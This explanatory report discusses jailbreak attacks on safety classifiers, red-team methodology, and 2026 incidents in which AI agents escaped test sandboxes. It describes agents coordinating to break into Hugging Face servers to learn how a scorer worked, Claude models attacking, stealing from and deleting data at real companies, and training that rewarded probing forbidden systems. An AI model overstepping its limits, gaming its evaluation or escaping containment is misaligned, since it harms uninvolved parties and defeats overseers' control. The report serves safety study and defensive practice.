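Their strongest attack, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, automatically searches for text to put in front of a question so that a classifier lets it through. Against the three models that Anthropic protects with its Constitutional Classifiers, the attack got past the latest classifier 92% to 100% of the time. It reduced the models' ability by less than 5%, perhaps because it leaves the question itself unchanged.

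This comes close to providing both kinds of result for one 2026 model, but it doesn't measure the rate of harmful help. Zhu and colleagues measured evasion on 25 harmful biology prompts and ability on the benchmark questions, so combining the figures again requires the independence assumption. A refusal by the model itself would presumably also get past the classifier and count as evasion. Jailbreaks may also reduce performance more on long tasks. In preliminary tests on an agentic task, they reduced the performance of a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 by 40% on average.

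Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic recommend that safety cases for frontier models not rely on jailbreaks making a model much less capable. That seems right, because an attacker can choose a jailbreak that reduces capability only a little.

### Whether larger models are harder to attack

The pass rate may also change as models grow. In an early Anthropic study, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) tested this by recruiting 324 crowdworkers, who made 38,961 attacks on four kinds of model at three sizes. The workers tried to get each model to say harmful or offensive things, without knowing which model they were attacking.

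| Kind of model | Attacks at 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters | Difficulty as size increased |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, with one example conversation | 1,151; 2,587; 1,414 | Flat |
| Prompted with 14 examples of good behaviour | 2,044; 2,174; 17,739 | Flat |
| Filtered, showing the 2 least harmful of 16 answers | 1,445; 1,263; 1,273 | Flat, but hardest at every size |
| Trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) | 2,498; 2,292; 3,081 | Harder |

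Prompting made no significant difference compared with the plain model, although it had seemed to work well in Anthropic's earlier tests with fixed questions. The filtered model was the hardest to attack, but it tended to stay harmless by being evasive, so its low rate of harmful answers alone might have made it look better than it was.

The study measured harm partly by scores from a preference model, which is trained to predict which answers people consider less harmful. Anthropic had used the same kind of model to choose the filtered answers and to train the RLHF models, so the scores may have favoured both. The workers also rated their own success. About 50 of them made roughly 80% of the attacks, so the results depend heavily on what those people thought to try.

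The later paper *HarmBench* (2024) compared 18 attack methods on 33 language models and found that success rates were very similar within a family of models but varied a lot between families. This suggests that training matters far more than size. The improvement in Anthropic's RLHF models may have been particular to how the company trained them.

If larger models are no harder to jailbreak but keep more of their ability when jailbroken, the danger increases while the pass rate stays the same, and a company that tracks only the pass rate would miss the increase. With the pass rate steady at 25%, doubling Model A's ability would double its success rate, and a smaller jailbreak tax would raise it further.

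### Whether either result sets a limit on harm

Bowen and colleagues argue that tests of a protected model give only a lower bound on the harm an attacker could cause, because somebody may find a better jailbreak. They are right about a determined attacker who has the same version, because if testers got a working protocol out of it, others can too.

A red team's reported success rate isn't always a lower bound on the harm that users could do. Testers may work with account bans switched off, or know which safeguard stopped them, so ordinary users may succeed less often. The grading can also inflate the figure. In the experiment by Wan and colleagues, matching refusal phrases missed 7 of the 48 responses that the human annotator counted as successes and added 27 that she didn't. If a test finds nothing, the lower bound is zero, which is no help because harm can't be less than zero, so the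 result is useful only if readers know how hard the testers tried.

In principle, testing without safeguards gives an upper bound, because refusals and classifiers can only reduce the help a user gets. But testers may fail to elicit everything the model can do, so Bowen and colleagues treat this result as a lower bound too.

OpenAI's figures show why that caution is needed. The near-final o1-preview with mitigations wrote more persuasive replies than the pre-mitigation version. On the task of finding a published Ebola genome in a public archive, the mitigated version scored 100% and the pre-mitigation version 0%, though OpenAI ran each only ten times. On a test about faults in laboratory protocols, the final o1-preview scored 81%, compared with 74.5% before mitigation. Safety training is unlikely to have taught it laboratory work, so the higher score may reflect other differences in post-training,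 since the final version came later.

Developers should compare the two versions on harmless tasks anyway, to check the helpful-only model for damage. If the protected model does better on any of these tasks, the upper bound taken from the helpful-only model is too low.

o1-preview's score on the payment test fell from 25.8% without safeguards to 11.6% with them. A better prompt could raise either score, so the true gap could be larger or smaller, and the measured drop doesn't show how much harm the safeguards prevented.

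Nikolić and colleagues ask developers to give researchers unprotected versions of their models, so that researchers can measure the tax on tasks that are actually harmful. They suggest starting with cybersecurity, because graders can check the results reliably. A red team with both versions could run the same hacking tasks on each and record how often an attack gets past the safeguards, how well the model does without them, and how well it does under attack. It could also count how many attempts produce a working exploit, which would remove the need to assume independence.

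## What can go wrong when testers get a less protected model

A model that will attempt dangerous tasks for a red team will also attempt them for anyone else who gets access to it, so developers have to weigh this risk when researchers ask for unprotected versions. In 2026 developers also learned that, even when every tester means well, a model can do damage during testing by attacking companies that have no part in the test.

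### Known costs and feared ones

The demand on staff time is one of the few undisputed drawbacks. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer's own staff have to set up the security for outside testers, and that a company may have nobody with the right experience or the time to do it.

Misuse by testers is mostly hypothetical so far. Charnock and colleagues imagine a malicious tester using a helpful-only model to carry out a cyberattack, but present this as an extreme case. Theft of a tester's access is a more practical worry. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that a group from an online forum had been using Claude Mythos Preview without permission. The group reportedly got in with some details from another company's data breach and the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no sign that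 the activity had spread beyond the contractor. The group reportedly didn't use the model for hacking. The same theft from a contractor with access to a helpful-only model could do much more harm.

Ahmad and colleagues worry that red teaming may expose a new jailbreak before the developer has fixed it. This risk is greater when testers can watch how the classifiers respond and refine their attacks, as UK AISI did. It is smaller with a helpful-only model, because testers don't need a jailbreak to get dangerous answers from it. A leak from those tests would more likely contain the answers themselves.

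Several other harms are also possible but undocumented. Testers who work for more than one developer may accidentally carry trade secrets between them, and both METR and Apollo work with OpenAI and Anthropic. Red teamers with their own research or business interests may gain an unfair advantage from early access. People who spend their days thinking like attackers and reading harmful material may suffer psychologically, and Ahmad and colleagues recommend mental health support, fair pay and informed consent. A model without refusals probably increases the psychological strain, because it writes material that a protected model would refuse to write.

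Charnock and colleagues, who published in January 2026, think developers can probably manage the security and staffing problems with methods that other industries already use. Neither their list of problems nor the one by Ahmad and colleagues includes a model attacking outsiders during a test. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 did this that January, but Anthropic didn't find out until August.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

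In July 2026 OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, to measure how well its models could attack software. The agents were supposed to work separately and without the internet. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI states in its technical report that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

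Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part and copied some private test data into a public dataset.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes which safeguards were missing. The company had switched off the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests, because a blocked request would hide what the model could do. The agents also ran without the standing instructions that customers' agents get and without the second model that reviews risky actions. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour, but didn't run them on these tests.

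The test environment also failed. OpenAI had checked the sandbox beforehand, but the agents found previously unknown flaws in a service connected to it. The tasks added to the problem. No model had solved 198 of them, and some of those may be impossible. Those 198 made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents believed the scorer would check whether they had found each answer in the intended way. The attack gained them nothing because OpenAI hadn't included that check.

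Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also had several chances to stop this earlier. An internal team saw an agent using the internet without permission in late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about the agents' network activity, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. After an outage in early July, OpenAI repaired the affected service and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

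The breach is hard to blame on the environment or the version alone. In later preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that giving the agents its production software and standing instructions could reduce their tendency to compromise outside systems by a factor of more than 100. The company also believes its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But the model's training also contributed. OpenAI found that one of the training runs behind the research model had rewarded agents for probing systems they weren't supposed to touch, and that they did this more as training went on.

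No outside tester was involved. OpenAI's own staff were testing OpenAI's own models on OpenAI's own computers.

### Four models in misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic found a fourth incident in August while gathering transcripts for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

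| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped when it recognised that they were real |
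| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task |

The same outside partner had built all four tests. As is normal for hacking tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released products. Someone had left an internet connection open by mistake, but the instructions told Claude it had no internet access. None of the instructions specified which systems Claude was allowed to attack.

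In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour, because Claude had kept writing that the internet it saw was a simulation. In a later assessment, Anthropic admits that it relied too heavily on what the model wrote. Its researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident, with clearer evidence that the systems were real. The model's behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7, by contrast, had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It became much less likely to go ahead when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

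Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness in the models. It also believes that none of them would have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended. Both explanations can be right, since a sealed environment keeps a reckless model from harming anyone. The missing safeguards mattered too, because the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the first three incidents. Anthropic hasn't yet studied the Opus 4.6 incident in the same depth.

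### UK AISI's tests, live and simulated

UK AISI also had an incident, between 25 and 28 July, during a hacking exercise for which it had deliberately given the agents internet access. In 10 of 122 runs, according to UK AISI, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

Both models were running without their cyber classifiers. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* notes that neither is sold in the configuration UK AISI tested.

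The actions included sending malicious files to real people. In one case an agent tried to get its code into a real software project, but the maintainer rejected it. Scientific American reports that UK AISI noticed the problem through unusual network traffic. The institute contained it within about an hour of noticing it. Its technical paper, which Willison (2026) quotes on his blog, describes the attempts as unsuccessful and reports no known real-world harm.

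Five of the seven models UK AISI tested did not do this, so an open connection and a hacking task weren't enough to cause the problem, although a fair comparison would need the number of runs for each model. The model version seems to have contributed more here than in Anthropic's incidents, but UK AISI had also given the agents a way to reach outsiders and had no control that stopped them in time.

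The institute later tested a similar danger in a full simulation, where no outsider could get hurt. In 29.2% of runs, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with its cyber classifiers off completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they rely on, although nobody had asked for one. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs. Astra almost never carried out such an attack when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly.

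OpenAI's own test, built from the Hugging Face break-in, had ranked the two models in the opposite order. A developer relying on that test alone would have thought Astra much safer to give to testers than it was.

### What changed for testers

Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models after the incidents, and briefly paused its own. By the end of August it had resumed both. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out what it now asks of every organisation that tests an unreleased model with reduced cyber safeguards:

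- Run the test in a sealed environment, with no internet access by default, and check the seal before each evaluation.
- Have the model try to break out first, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox.
- Confirm that each task has a solution, because agents with an impossible task often look for one outside the exercise.
- Tell the model what it may and may not do, including which systems it may attack.
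- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and end any run that goes out of bounds.

Anthropic wants testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If the second sentence turns out to be false, the model has some reason to doubt that anything else it sees is real. The first is still a clear instruction even if somebody misconfigures the network.

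For tests that need a live connection, Anthropic will work with the testers to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that leaves its assigned targets. The company is preparing similar rules for partners who use Mythos 5, which also runs without cyber safeguards. That makes sense, because a security firm using the model for defensive work could have the same accident as a red team.

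OpenAI's new requirements mostly concern its own research systems. It is moving risky work into more isolated sandboxes and now uses technical controls to keep that work from reaching the internet, either directly or through another service. It requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluations, and whenever a model of Astra's class uses tools for any purpose. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

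None of this stopped outside testers from getting less protected versions, as SecureBio and UK AISI did for GPT-6 Astra.

### Fewer testers or better isolation

One response to the incidents is to give such versions to fewer people under tighter conditions. Each extra organisation is another place where somebody may leave a connection open. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each one has a 2% chance of doing this during a campaign. With ten organisations, the chance of at least one such mistake is about 18%:

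1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18

Cutting the number of testers from ten to one would bring the risk down to 2%. But so would a check before each campaign that caught nine mistakes out of ten, since each organisation's chance would fall to 0.2%:

1 − 0.998¹⁰ ≈ 0.02

The developer could then keep all ten testers. Real mistakes aren't independent like this. All four of Anthropic's incidents involved tests from one partner, which suggests that who the testers are matters more than how many there are.

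The worst incident, OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, is also poor evidence for restricting outsiders, because it could have happened even if OpenAI had refused all outside access. The developers were no quicker than outside testers to notice problems, either. UK AISI detected its incident within days, while Anthropic took about seven months to find the one from January.

People who favour keeping access open can reply that the tests revealed what developers needed to know, and that the isolation was at fault. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment this severe. If nobody had run the models without safeguards, the company might still not know how far Mythos 5 would go to finish a task, and the vetted users who have that model without cyber safeguards might have found out instead.

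This is a good reason to run the tests, but a weak excuse for the break-ins. The companies that Claude and OpenAI's agents broke into hadn't agreed to take part, and a useful finding doesn't compensate them. Isolating a model is also hard. OpenAI had validated its sandbox, and the agents still got out. Another agent got out during training in September and reached a public chatbot, weeks after the company had announced its new controls. A test of how well a model can hack is partly a test of its sandbox, so developers should expect a better model to find a flaw eventually.

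Testers can resolve much of the disagreement by removing only the safeguards that interfere with what they're measuring. Refusals and blocking classifiers interfere, but a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and stops the run when the model attacks a stranger doesn't, since such an attack was never part of the test. OpenAI had a reason to switch off its classifiers during ExploitGym, but it didn't need to leave out the monitors to measure the models' hacking ability. The standing instructions are a harder case because they may make a model more cautious on legitimate tasks too. Testers could compare the model's scores with and without them.

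The right conditions also depend on the subject of the test. The Hugging Face break-in and the incidents at Anthropic and UK AISI happened in hacking tests, where agents could run commands on a computer for hours. OpenAI's agents had also got onto the internet without permission during training runs in May, so other work with tools carries some of the same risk. When a virologist types questions into a chat window, the model can't attack anyone, and the main danger is that someone copies or steals the answers. A sealed network does little to prevent that, so the developer should concentrate on whom it trusts and what they can take away. Biology tests that give agents tools need both kinds of protection.

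On balance, the incidents are a better reason to impose stricter conditions than to allow fewer testers. Stricter conditions will reduce the number of testers anyway, because a small research group may not be able to afford a hardened sandbox and someone to watch it. Developers could reduce this problem by providing the test environment, but an error in it would then affect everyone who used it.

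### Safer ways to give access

On-site testing keeps sensitive material inside the developer's building. Charnock and colleagues describe document review rooms, escorts and background checks, all of which other industries use. To investigate the break-in, two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, recently spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They read unredacted transcripts there, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report and allowed them only thirty excerpts from the models' reasoning. METR reports that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions.

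METR estimates that it used about $400,000 in free API credits during the visit, and OpenAI's staff had to answer questions and collect data while still investigating the break-in. METR admits that its concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its judgement calls on the report, though it stands by its findings. On-site testing protects secrets, but it can put testers under pressure to stay on good terms with their host. It also wouldn't have contained OpenAI's agents, because they were already on site.

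A controlled interface is cheaper and keeps the weights on the developer's servers, where they are harder to steal. Recording what testers do also makes misuse easier to trace. However, an agent's commands may still run on the tester's computers, where a mistake in the network settings can let the agent reach the internet, so those commands should run in a sealed environment.

Charnock and colleagues also recommend temporary accounts that expire automatically and give each tester only the access they need. If the contractor's credentials in the Mythos Preview case had expired when the work was finished, the forum group could have used them for less time. Expiry dates don't help while the tester is still working, so the developer should also watch for unusual use of the account. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers appoint one person to coordinate each evaluation and follow common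 standards, so that staff don't have to negotiate these terms every time.

For hacking tests, the most promising remedy is a simulated network. In some of Anthropic's tests, a second model writes the computers' response to each command, so the agent can attack what looks like a real company without touching one. When Anthropic recreated parts of its incidents in a misconfigured hacking exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%. Testers can repeat such an experiment on every new version, which would be irresponsible on the live internet.

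Models may recognise a simulation, which makes test results harder to interpret. In Anthropic's recreation of the Mythos 5 incident, the two newer models took harmful actions only after writing that their environment was simulated. They were right, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to the real world. A model that attacks a fake company because it has identified the company as fake may be harmless. But Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation while it was attacking real systems, so testers can't dismiss a bad result just because the model wrote that its environment was simulated.
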